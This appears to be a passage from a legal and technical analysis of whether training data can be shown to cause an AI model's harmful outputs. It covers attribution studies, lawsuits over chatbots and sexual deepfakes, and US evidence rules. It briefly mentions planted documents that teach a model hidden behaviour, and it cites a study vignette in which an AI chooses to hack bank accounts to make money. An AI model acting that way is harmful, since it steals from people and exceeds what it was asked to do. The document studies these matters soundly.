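A software firm may buy its whole fine-tuning dataset from one provider, but a large general-purpose model is trained on data from an enormous number of sources. The supplier of any one source can argue that the model would have behaved the same without it. Dai and Gifford tested that argument on image generators by removing one source at a time (*Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, 2024; full study in *Nature Communications*, August 2026). They found that the larger the training dataset, the less any single source mattered to a generated image.

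### An image generator with removable parts

The image generators were diffusion models, which make images from random noise. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current image, and the software removes part of it. To find out whether an image depended on a particular artist, an expert could train a second model without that artist's work and start it from the same noise. Testing 744 artists this way would require training 744 extra models.

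Dai and Gifford avoided this by building each generator as an ensemble of diffusion models, usually 22 or 24. Each model trained on about half of the data, and the generator averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every model trained on that artist's work and averaged the rest. The remaining models had not trained on that work, so nobody had to estimate what they would have produced without it.

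The method depends on how the researchers divided the data. In a small version with four models and six sources, each source goes to a different pair of models:

| Source | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| B | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| C | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| D | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| E | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| F | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Switching off models 1 and 2 removes source A completely, while models 3 and 4 still cover the other five sources. This works for every source, because each goes to two models and no two sources go to the same pair. Larger ensembles can handle far more sources. With 22 models and each source assigned to 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations.

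Removing A also gives F more weight, because half of the original models were trained on F but both of the remaining ones were. If the image changes, F's added weight may explain part of the change, so an image that stays the same is stronger evidence than one that changes.

*When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's announcement of the study, reports that Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data. The images were about equally good by standard measures. The ensembles did poorly with little data but improved faster as the amount grew.

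Two generators can make equally good images but depend on their sources differently, so the researchers also checked their result by retraining. They trained 1,282 separate models and again found that single images mattered less in larger datasets. But the datasets were small sets of handwritten digits, according to Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, an article on an image-industry blog. Nobody has made the same check on a large collection of photographs or paintings.

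### The counterfactual radius

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed every source in turn and measured how far the new image was from the original. They called the largest of these distances the counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest value of d(y, y₋ₛ) over all sources s

Here y is the original image, y₋ₛ is the image generated without source s, and d is a measure of distance, such as the combined difference between the two images' pixels. If removing each of four artists separately changes an image by 3, 5, 2 and 40 units, the radius is 40. A large radius means at least one source made a substantial difference. A radius of zero means the generator would have produced the same image if any single source had been removed.

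One of the datasets contained 1,336 public-domain artworks by 744 artists. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows an image from the generator trained on this dataset beside the 744 versions it would have produced, each with a different artist left out. In a dataset this small, a single artist could still matter. Kaptur describes a generated image whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image substantially. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones left an image essentially unchanged.

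The full study used 24 ensembles and datasets of 256 to 162,770 images. The average radius shrank as the datasets grew, roughly following a power law, so each doubling of the dataset reduced the radius by about the same proportion. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. They also found it when they removed all the photographs of one person, used text prompts, or compared the meaning of images instead of their pixels.

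In the 2024 experiments, a radius of exactly zero was rare, occurring in 14 of 3,731 images from a generator that made digits out of purely black and white pixels. For ordinary images, the researchers suggest choosing a threshold below which the differences are too small to matter. In a legal case, the right threshold would depend on the injury. If a generated picture of a medicine label showed a dose of 80 mg instead of 30 mg, correcting the first digit would hardly change the picture but would change the dose the patient took.

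### Why a source stops mattering

A source can lose its effect in a large dataset because the other data dilutes it or because the other data can replace it. Suppose many equal suppliers' data together adds 50 dangerous answers in every 100:

| Suppliers removed | Fall in dangerous answers if the contributions add up | Fall if any one supplier's data is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.05 | 0 |
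| Half of them | 25 | 0 |
| All of them | 50 | 50 |

A supplier that is one of a thousand would almost certainly escape liability under the but-for test, whether the suppliers' contributions add up to cause the harmful behaviour or any one supplier's data would have been enough. But a court that relaxed the test might treat these two situations differently. In the first, each supplier resembles the employer whose dust accumulated in the foundry worker's lungs, while in the second the suppliers are more like the merging fires.

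Dai and Gifford's results suggest that other data can replace a removed source. If the sources' contributions simply added together, removing a fixed percentage of the data would have about the same effect in a dataset of any size. According to MIT, the researchers held the removed fraction constant, and the effect still shrank as the dataset grew. They conjecture, as Kaptur notes, that a large dataset contains the same useful features many times over, so the remaining data can supply whatever one source would have taught. If so, removing duplicates from the dataset might make a model's outputs easier to attribute.

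Dai draws a stronger conclusion, that data whose removal changes nothing "didn't affect the output", but this doesn't follow if other data would have produced the same output. Suppose a general model learned from a thousand websites the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The operator of any one site could truthfully say that the patient would have received the same advice without it. The model still learned from that site, and the site would pass the NESS test if its text was a necessary part of some smaller set that would have been enough to teach the model the same claim.

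A source still matters if no other data can replace it. In an early test, Dai and Gifford treated each kind of image, such as one digit or one type of clothing, as a single source. Removing a kind generally made the generators produce fewer images of it, whether the researchers switched off models or retrained without it. Pullovers appeared to become more common after retraining without them, but the researchers think the counting software confused them with shirts and dresses. A small supplier of unusual data could therefore be a but-for cause even when a much larger supplier of common data is not.

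### How far the result reaches

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* overstates the study's result with a headline that such proof is impossible. Dai and Gifford built their own generators because developers of commercial ones do not publish their training data. Their largest dataset had 162,770 images, compared with about a billion for a commercial generator. Attribution may be even weaker with a billion images, but this is an extrapolation. Averaging many models, as their ensemble does, could itself also make an image less dependent on any one source.

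Each source also made up a tiny share of its dataset. In the dataset of 50,000 artworks, the average artist contributed about 24 images, or 0.05 per cent. In the largest dataset of celebrity photographs, the average person accounted for about 0.01 per cent. A picture agency that supplied a tenth of a dataset, including nearly all of its photographs of surgery, could have a much greater effect. Dai and Gifford acknowledge in their 2024 paper that they did not test removing combinations of sources.

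The study covers only diffusion models, and MIT says it is still unknown whether attribution also decays this way in large language models. They may well behave in the same way, because the redundancy comes from the data rather than from image generation. Similarly, in the career-advice experiment, removing a random fifth of the fine-tuning examples made almost no difference. But a few planted documents can still affect a model trained on a very large dataset, presumably because ordinary text contains nothing that would teach the same hidden behaviour.

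### Memorised outputs

Models sometimes reproduce training examples almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on earlier findings that particular words in a prompt can trigger a copy of a training image. Kaptur says that Dai and Gifford accept that commercial generators still produce near-copies, at a rate of roughly one in a million images. At that rate, a service making ten million images a day would produce about ten near-copies daily.

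*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites research linking memorisation to dataset size, the number of duplicates and model capacity. When developers fine-tuned a generator by training a small adapter, memorisation increased with the adapter's capacity. A provider whose images made up most of a small fine-tuning dataset would therefore have more reason to worry about near-copies than one whose images were among a billion others.

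A near-copy is good evidence that the model learned from the work, but it may not identify who supplied it. If three providers each included the same photograph, removing one provider's copy leaves two. The evidence of who supplied it is stronger if one provider's copy has a distinguishing mark. Suppose the health chatbot repeated the false advice about ibuprofen together with a misspelled drug name that appeared only in the purchased pairs. The misspelling would connect the answer to that dataset, but the software firm's expert would still have to ask whether the chatbot would have given equally dangerous advice in different words without it.

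Removing a file from a dataset is also different from imagining that nobody had made the work. Yavuz asked Dai whether a generator could produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of Hockney's paintings. Dai thought it might, because the data could still contain parodies and glimpses of the painting. If Hockney had never painted it, those would not exist either. For a dataset provider, the relevant comparison is the dataset without the provider's files, because the provider's act was to supply them. If the defendant had instead published the original falsehood about ibuprofen, a court might also have to exclude every later article that repeated it.

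### Resemblance without dependence

Claimants often start by comparing an output with a similar work. In Dai and Gifford's larger datasets, the training image that most resembled an output usually had little effect on it. They found very close matches for generated digits in a set of 8,192 images, but removing a match did not visibly change the digit. Kaptur reports that the error rate of identifying sources by resemblance approached 100 per cent as the datasets grew.

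Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, found a similar gap in music. They proposed paying royalties according to how much each training piece influenced a generated one, and tested whether similarity could serve as a cheaper guide. One of their models had trained further on 28,000 pieces transcribed from pop songs and then generated 500 new ones. The researchers retrained it without random groups of pieces and measured how much less likely it became to generate the same music. They compared these results with the predictions of two attribution methods and three computer measures of musical similarity:

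| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| LoGra, an attribution method that compresses gradients | 0.410 |
| TRAK | 0.366 |
| PMI similarity | 0.068 |
| MERT similarity | 0.016 |
| CLAP similarity | 0.014 |

The attribution methods were only moderately accurate, but similarity had almost no predictive value. Similarity was more informative for the few most influential pieces, which tended to sound like the generated music. Some other similar pieces had strongly negative attribution scores, so the model would probably have been more likely to generate the music if it had not been trained on them. When people rated pairs of pieces by ear, their results were much like those of the similarity measures.

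The researchers also looked for pieces with high attribution scores and low similarity, which they called "hidden influencers". Removing these made the model less likely to generate a piece of its own music than removing the same number of random pieces did. A model may learn from one song how a chord progression usually resolves, and use this in a song with a different melody, rhythm and instruments. Two songs can also sound alike because both follow a convention that thousands of others follow, in which case removing one from the training data would make little difference to how likely the model is to generate the other.

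James Grimmelmann, a law professor who commented on Dai and Gifford's study for MIT, thinks attribution will probably fail for the models that matter and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Resemblance can still be useful evidence in a copyright case, where the claimant has to prove similarity, but it is much weaker evidence that a model's dangerous behaviour depended on a particular dataset.

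### If every contributor is excused

Dai notes that the results are ironic, because if training on other people's work is an infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". A developer could answer each artist by removing that artist's work and showing that the image stayed the same. But Dai adds that if all artists objected together and the developer had to remove every artwork, there would be no model.

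This raises an objection to applying the but-for test to one source at a time. Suppose a thousand suppliers each sold data containing the same falsehood about ibuprofen, and each could prove that the chatbot would have repeated it without that supplier's data. The patient would still have been safe if none of them had made the error. Excusing each supplier would leave the patient with no claim against any of them, and each additional careless supplier would strengthen the others' defence. The U.S. Supreme Court worried about a similar result in *Paroline*.

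The objection is weaker when one company chose all the data. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that removing any one supplier's data would have made no difference, because it is responsible for the whole selection. If careful checks would have removed the falsehood from every supplier's data, the developer's failure to run those checks can pass the but-for test. Yavuz similarly argues that in copyright, a developer may be liable for how it trained a model even if nobody can trace a particular output to its training data. The suppliers' defence matters more when the developer has taken reasonable care, cannot pay the compensation, or wants the suppliers to share the cost.

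As in a claim against a single supplier, the test should correct only the careless errors, not remove all the data. Removing all the data would make every contributor a cause of every output, including a hospital whose correct leaflet was in the dataset. If the chatbot would still have learned the falsehood from innocent forum posts, the careless suppliers would not be a but-for cause, even taken together. The patient would then have to rely on an exception such as the American rule for merging fires.

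### Removing whole groups

An expert can test the aggregate argument by removing sources together. Some researchers evaluate attribution methods this way. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) proposed that if a method has found the influential images, a model retrained without them should be unable to produce the output. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a dataset of about 100,000 images, removing the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 that a method ranked highest. They thought the test would take too much computation for Stable Diffusion, because it requires training a new model for every output and every method.

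*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation called machine unlearning, which needs less computation. The finished generator is briefly trained further so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen group of images. This training directs the generator away from the group, for example by teaching it to treat a request for an abstract painting more like a request for a sketch, while keeping its behaviour on the remaining data close to what it was. The group's score is how much less probable the original output becomes, estimated using a standard lower bound on the logarithm of its probability.

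The researchers compared the scores with actual retraining. They used 10 classes of small photographs, such as cars and birds, and 16 artistic styles. The figures are how often each method picked the same most influential group as retraining did:

| Method | Photograph classes | Artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| DAS, a gradient method | 71.6% | Not tested |
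| An earlier unlearning method | Not tested | 4.7% |
| Random choice | 10% | 6.3% |

GUDA took about two hours for the photographs, compared with 208 for retraining, and about nine hours for the styles, compared with 46. But it ranked the wrong style first more often than the right one, and its ranking of all the groups correlated only weakly with the true ranking (about 0.25 in both tests). Even when GUDA ranks the right group first, the result shows only that this group mattered more than the others, not that the harmful feature would have disappeared without it.

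The test with artistic styles also had a limited counterfactual. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained version of Stable Diffusion again without one style, so the generator kept whatever it had learned about that style in pretraining. This would be the right comparison in a dispute over fine-tuning data, but it does not show what would have happened if the style had also been missing from the pretraining data.

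GUDA assumes that each image belongs to only one group, but a group does not have to be a style or a supplier. An expert could in principle define a group as every careless supplier's false statements about ibuprofen and adapt the method to a language model, though Murata and colleagues caution that any such extension would need new validation. If the dangerous answers disappeared, the patient would have evidence that the suppliers' errors together caused the harm. This would not show that any one supplier's errors were necessary, so the patient would still need a legal rule that holds individual suppliers liable for harm the group caused.

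## Claims in court and the admission of attribution evidence

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of Character Technologies' chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She blamed the model's training data, among other things. Claimants in later lawsuits have made similar allegations about image generators. They have sued companies that built or backed the models rather than the suppliers of particular datasets. That makes their task easier, because a company that chose all its data cannot argue that removing one source would have changed nothing.

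### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies ran an app on which users talked to chatbots playing fictional people. Setzer used it for ten months, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that the app's design was a substantial factor in his death. Her argument relied partly on "garbage in, garbage out", a programmers' saying about bad data. The website Humanoid Liability quotes her allegation that the model's datasets were widely known for toxic conversations and sexually explicit material, and possibly included images of child abuse.

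In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The court dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, including those against Google.

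Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google had made a component of it. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the model while working at Google, and that Google had later supplied processors the app could not exist without. The court held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

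The court also said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology that Google had made publicly available, a limit that matters to anyone who publishes data. It cited an earlier case in which brand-name drug companies did not become component suppliers when a generic manufacturer copied their label.

The court did not decide whether any training data had caused Setzer's death. The defect it discussed in connection with Google was the model's human-like manner, which allegedly led him to read too much into its words. It also held that the app was a product only for claims that arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

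That distinction favours claims that do not depend on training data. Garcia would have had to prove that proper age checks would probably have kept her son off the app or changed what he could do there. A claim about the training data would have required evidence that a model trained on cleaner data would have behaved differently in his conversations, and Character Technologies could have replied that a model can learn romantic dialogue from ordinary novels.

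No jury considered either argument. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

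### The lawsuits over sexual images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), can edit photographs. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Several groups of claimants sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

The first of these class actions, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp*, began in January 2026. A woman had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and Grok had turned it into a revealing one. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes her allegation that xAI did not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the images if xAI had done so. This is a but-for claim about a whole category of data, so no expert would have to trace Grok's ability to a single source. KQED's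 *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the parties were still arguing that summer about whether to pause the case and move it to Texas.

In March, three girls from Tennessee brought a separate class action. Their complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), lists filtered training data as one of many standard safeguards. The others include testing by outside experts before release, blocking certain requests, checking images before users see them, and matching them against databases of known abuse images. To establish causation, the plaintiffs would only need to prove that any one of these would probably have prevented the harm. An expert can add a filter to a finished generator and repeat the original request, which is far easier than retraining the generator on different data.

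On 14 July 2026, the claimants added two more victims to the case and a second defendant, Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image generators. The girls allege that the app used to alter their photographs relied on Stability AI's tools. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain images of child sexual abuse. They also say it introduced stronger restrictions in a later version, then removed them from the next because users disliked them. Stability AI called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

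### What the abuse images in LAION-5B may have caused

The dataset behind the early versions came from the non-profit LAION. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* summarises a 2023 Stanford study which found that LAION's largely unguided collection of web images included a significant amount of explicit material, some of it child abuse images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory carried out the study on LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. He identified 3,226 entries he suspected were abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. He considered this a significant undercount, partly because many links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following year.

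The suspected images made up about one entry in 1.8 million. A tiny share can still change a model's behaviour if no other data would have the same effect, as with deliberately planted documents. In this case, other data could have. Thiel warned that a generator could combine what it had learned separately about children and about sexual activity, so the abuse images might not have changed its output drastically, though he thought they probably had some influence.

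A claimant therefore has to choose the comparison carefully. If a generator trained on adult pornography and ordinary family photographs would have produced the same pictures, removing only the abuse images would not have prevented the harm. The March complaint raises this difficulty by alleging that no one can prevent a model that sexualises adults from doing the same to children. That allegation weakens any claim that the illegal images were a but-for cause, but it supports the argument that a careful developer would have removed all sexual content.

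Stability AI's products offer some evidence about that wider comparison. The company said it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, but research cited by Michigan Public found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of such content. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. An expert would do better to train two otherwise identical generators, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

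Experts mostly cannot run even that experiment on the abuse images themselves. Possessing the images is a crime in the United States, so an expert cannot simply copy the original dataset and train a model with and without them.

A survivor of childhood abuse filed another lawsuit against xAI on 26 August 2026, and her case depends more heavily on particular data. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports her allegations that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok has generated new images of her. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) adds an allegation that xAI also trained Grok on images Grok had generated, which could reinforce what the model had already learned.

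In the cases involving uploaded photographs, the victim's likeness came from the photograph, and the training data supplied only the ability to alter it. An expert could test whether Grok can produce this survivor's likeness from written requests alone. If it can, the training data is the most likely source. To argue that the images were in the data, she relies partly on Grok's terms, which treat anything posted on X as training material. She also refers to hash values, the digital fingerprints that investigators use to recognise known files. A matching hash could prove that a file was in the dataset, but not that Grok's output would have been different without it.

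Part of her claim may not depend on whether the images affected Grok's output. Masha's Law, a federal statute, lets victims sue over offences that include possessing such images. If xAI unlawfully held them to train Grok, that offence was complete before Grok generated anything. The survivor would still have to prove that she suffered a personal injury as a result.

### Duty, products and components

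A claimant who sues a dataset provider for negligence in the United States may lose before the court reaches causation, because the claimant must first show that the provider owed them a duty. The Florida court in *Garcia* found a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk to others and the defendants could control that risk. A dataset provider controls its data until the sale, but the customer then decides how to use the data, whether to test the resulting model and who can access it.

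On this reasoning, the provider of the medical pairs would probably struggle to deny a duty, because the risk was obvious and it could have checked the pairs before the sale. An organisation that publishes billions of links for general research has a better argument, although Thiel's findings make it harder to plead ignorance about unfiltered web images. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect claimants to use AI companies' own warnings in the same way, as proof that the companies foresaw the danger. They also expect company lawyers to press the companies to be less candid, which could give dataset providers less warning of known risks.

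A strict product liability claim needs a product, and courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass.

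A dataset has something in common with both. The faulty ibuprofen pairs are made of words, like the encyclopedia, but the customer buys them to run through training software and may never read them, which is closer to how a pilot uses a chart. The comparison to a chart is weaker for a collection of novels or news articles, whose authors wrote for human readers.

If a dataset is a product, it may also be a component of the finished chatbot. According to the American Law Institute's commentary on component makers, a basic raw material such as sand cannot be defectively designed. A manufacturer that uses it for something unsuitable is responsible, but a supplier of contaminated material can be liable. On this approach, a developer that trains a medical chatbot on a general web scrape would be responsible for that choice, while the supplier of a medical dataset with false answers could be liable.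 A provider that gives its data away could also rely on the limit in *Garcia* for publicly available technology, but that limit was one trial court's view of Florida law, and the dispute was not about data.

### Bad data as a manufacturing defect

American law usually separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, even if the maker took all possible care. To prove a design defect, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the danger.

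Herbosch (2025) accepts in *Liability for AI Agents* that this distinction does not fit AI neatly, but sees a "compelling case" for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch makes this proposal as part of a broader argument that tort law needs targeted changes to deal with AI rather than a new system.

The classification could decide the health chatbot case, because it changes the comparison the expert makes. In a negligence claim, the expert removes only the errors that a reasonable check would have caught, and the probability of causation is about 8 per cent if those errors never prevented a dangerous answer. If the 400 faulty pairs are a manufacturing defect, the expert corrects all of them, including any that a careful check would have missed, and the probability rises to at least 92 per cent.

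A court can compare a cracked bottle with other bottles, but every copy of a chatbot contains the same parameters, so the court would have to compare the training data with what the developer meant to use. It could do this if the developer specified that every answer must agree with current prescribing information. The comparison is much harder if the developer meant to collect whatever a web crawler found, because the errors then result from a design decision.

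A dataset can also be "inadequate" because something is missing. If the firm decided to train its chatbot without any examples about blood thinners, the dataset matches the plan, and the fault lies in the plan. Even where the classification works, it mainly helps a claimant against the company that made the chatbot. To hold the dataset provider liable under the same rule, the court would have to accept that the dataset was itself a product.

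The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the injury. Herbosch thinks courts can handle this question of causation, and compares it to medical malpractice, where judges often have to rule without knowing for certain what proper treatment would have achieved.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

A party would normally call an expert witness to present an attribution estimate as proof. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence controls expert testimony in American federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The judge decides this before the jury hears the expert. A December 2023 amendment made this burden of proof explicit because some judges had been leaving these questions to juries.

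The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court told judges to assess for themselves whether scientific testimony is reliable, and suggested several factors for them to consider, none of them decisive. In 1999 it extended this approach to testimony from engineers and other technical experts. Some state courts still rely mainly on whether scientists generally accept a method.

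Attribution does well on the first factor, whether anyone can test the method, because retraining can prove an estimate wrong. For a large pretrained model, though, a court would probably have to accept tests on smaller models.

The known or potential error rate is a weaker point. The usual measure, the LDS, does not give the rate at which a method wrongly identifies a but-for cause. An expert could measure that rate by dividing the data into groups, predicting which ones are but-for causes of a behaviour, and retraining without each group in turn. Suppose the results for 200 groups were as follows:

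| Method's prediction (invented figures) | But-for cause on retraining | Not a but-for cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Not a cause | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The method is right about 180 of the 200 groups, so the expert could truthfully testify that it is 90 per cent accurate. But only 9 of the 28 groups it identifies as causes, or 32 per cent, really are causes. Most groups have no decisive effect, so mistaking even a small share of them for causes produces more wrong identifications than right ones. A judge should therefore ask what percentage of the identified groups are really causes. A wrong identification is less likely if the claimant already had another reason to suspect the group, such as a misspelling that appears in both the group and the chatbot's answer.

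Peer review is easier to show for the general methods than for their use in a lawsuit. Koh and Liang presented their work on influence functions at a peer-reviewed conference, and *Nature Communications* published Dai and Gifford's study. But reviewers of such papers do not check the code an expert later writes for one claimant. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave particular weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the litigation. An expert who uses a published method with its published settings is in a better position than one who adapts it after seeing the disputed answer.

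Under *Daubert*, judges also consider whether standards control the use of the technique. American forensic DNA laboratories work under written quality standards and outside audits. Attribution has no comparable system, and an expert has considerable freedom to choose the damping constant, the measure of behaviour and the grouping of the data. The parties could limit this freedom by agreeing before the analysis on which data to remove, how many models to train and what size of effect would count.

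General acceptance depends on which technique the expert uses. Machine learning researchers judge other methods against retraining, so a direct comparison of retrained models should face little opposition in principle. Approximations such as influence functions are more controversial, and researchers have disagreed for years about how well these functions work in deep networks. A published method can also be widely used for cleaning data without being accepted as proof of what caused a particular answer.

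Finally, the testimony must fit the question in the case. In the Supreme Court's example, evidence about the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but it does not show that someone was likely to behave irrationally under a full moon. An accurate estimate of how the purchased pairs affected the chatbot's average error on medical text may likewise be of little help in deciding whether it would have recommended ibuprofen to this patient. An experiment that removes all 50,000 pairs does not measure the effect of the breach if the breach was a failure to correct 100 of them.

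*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) suggests how a judge might treat results from a substitute model. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony and said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and an expert's opinion. Using a small model to draw conclusions about a large one raises a somewhat similar problem, because the same data can affect the two differently. An expert who relies on a small model should test several sizes and show that the effect does not fade or reverse as model size increases.

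The fit requirement can also exclude accurate evidence of a modest effect. In the 1995 *Daubert* decision, the appeals court applied California law and required the families' statistical evidence to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a court applied the same threshold to the health chatbot, an increase from 55 to 60 dangerous answers in 100 would fall far short, although so small an increase would not rule out causation. A claimant might still get the experiment admitted by offering it alongside evidence about the particular conversation.

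Retraining experiments on a fine-tuned model have a good chance of meeting Rule 702 if the expert makes the right comparison and reports the variation between runs. A score from an approximate method, unsupported by any retraining of the disputed model, is much more vulnerable to exclusion. It could still help lawyers decide which data to investigate, since Rule 702 does not govern how an expert finds a hypothesis to test.

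### Proposed Rule 707

Someone might try to present an attribution score without an expert, for example by attaching a commercial tool's output to a witness statement. Under the federal judiciary's proposed Rule 707, such machine-generated evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence given by a witness. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

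The judiciary published the proposed rule in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force. It must still pass through further committees and the Supreme Court before going to Congress, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

The new rule would probably have little effect on serious attribution evidence. A jury would need an expert to explain what data the analysis removed and why that comparison matters, and Rule 702 already applies to the expert. The new rule would mainly stop a party from avoiding those questions by presenting the software's output alone.

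### Obtaining the training records

American litigants can demand relevant documents and data from one another through discovery, and from others by subpoena. To repeat a training run, an expert needs the exact training data, the starting model, the code and settings, the order of the examples and the random seeds. Some attribution methods also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the expert can use these to confirm that the repeated run follows the original. The expert also needs the released version of the model and a record of the harmful conversation.

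Courts limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case. The health chatbot's 50,000 training pairs would fit on a memory stick, so the software firm would struggle to argue that producing them is too burdensome. A large developer has stronger grounds for resisting a demand for its whole pretraining dataset, which is enormous and may contain trade secrets and personal information.

One compromise is to let the opposing party inspect training data on the developer's own computers. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* searched training data on machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024 its lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the search results and that the recovered files had lost their names and folder structure. In an attribution dispute, a court could instead appoint a neutral expert to run agreed experiments on the developer's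 systems. This would also help an outsider who could otherwise only estimate the training data's effects using a substitute model.

Missing records have different consequences depending on what they are:

| Missing record | What the expert can still do |
|---|---|
| Random seeds or order of examples | Train several new models and compare averages, but not repeat the original run |
| Checkpoints | Repeat the run if everything else survives, or use methods that need only the final model |
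| The model from which fine-tuning began | Estimate effects from the final model, but not repeat the fine-tuning exactly |
| The disputed data | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but not separate one supplier's part |
| The released version or the conversation | Measure a general tendency in another version, with weaker evidence about this answer |

The legal consequences depend mainly on when and why the records were lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it should expect a lawsuit. If the party fails and the information is lost and cannot be replaced, the court may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The court must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information before it can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to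 that party.

A developer that routinely deleted checkpoints years before anyone complained would usually face no penalty. The claimant must still prove causation and may have only weak evidence. English courts can be more generous to claimants where the defendant had a duty to keep the records, as they were to the ship's worker in *Keefe*. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies' extensive records to help claimants, but a company's emails and test reports are better evidence of what it knew than of how a dataset affected its model.

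Some remedies that claimants seek could destroy evidence. Garcia asked for detailed information about how Character Technologies had used children's data in training, and for the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data. If a court ordered deletion too early, claimants in other cases could no longer test those models. A judge could avoid this by taking a model out of use and keeping a sealed copy until the related cases end.

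### How jurors may see the evidence

In most American injury trials, a jury decides whether the defendant caused the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* offers some evidence about how its members might approach the question. The researchers gave British and American adults a story in which a person used an AI system and the system stole money by hacking bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 participants read one of three versions and rated how far the person and the AI had each caused the loss, from 0 to 100:

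| Version of the story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The person told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the method | 48 | 78 |

Participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without the person and without the AI. In the first version, the two estimates did not differ significantly, but participants rated the person much higher as a cause. They were therefore applying more than the but-for test, and seem to have given more weight to whoever had decided to break the law.

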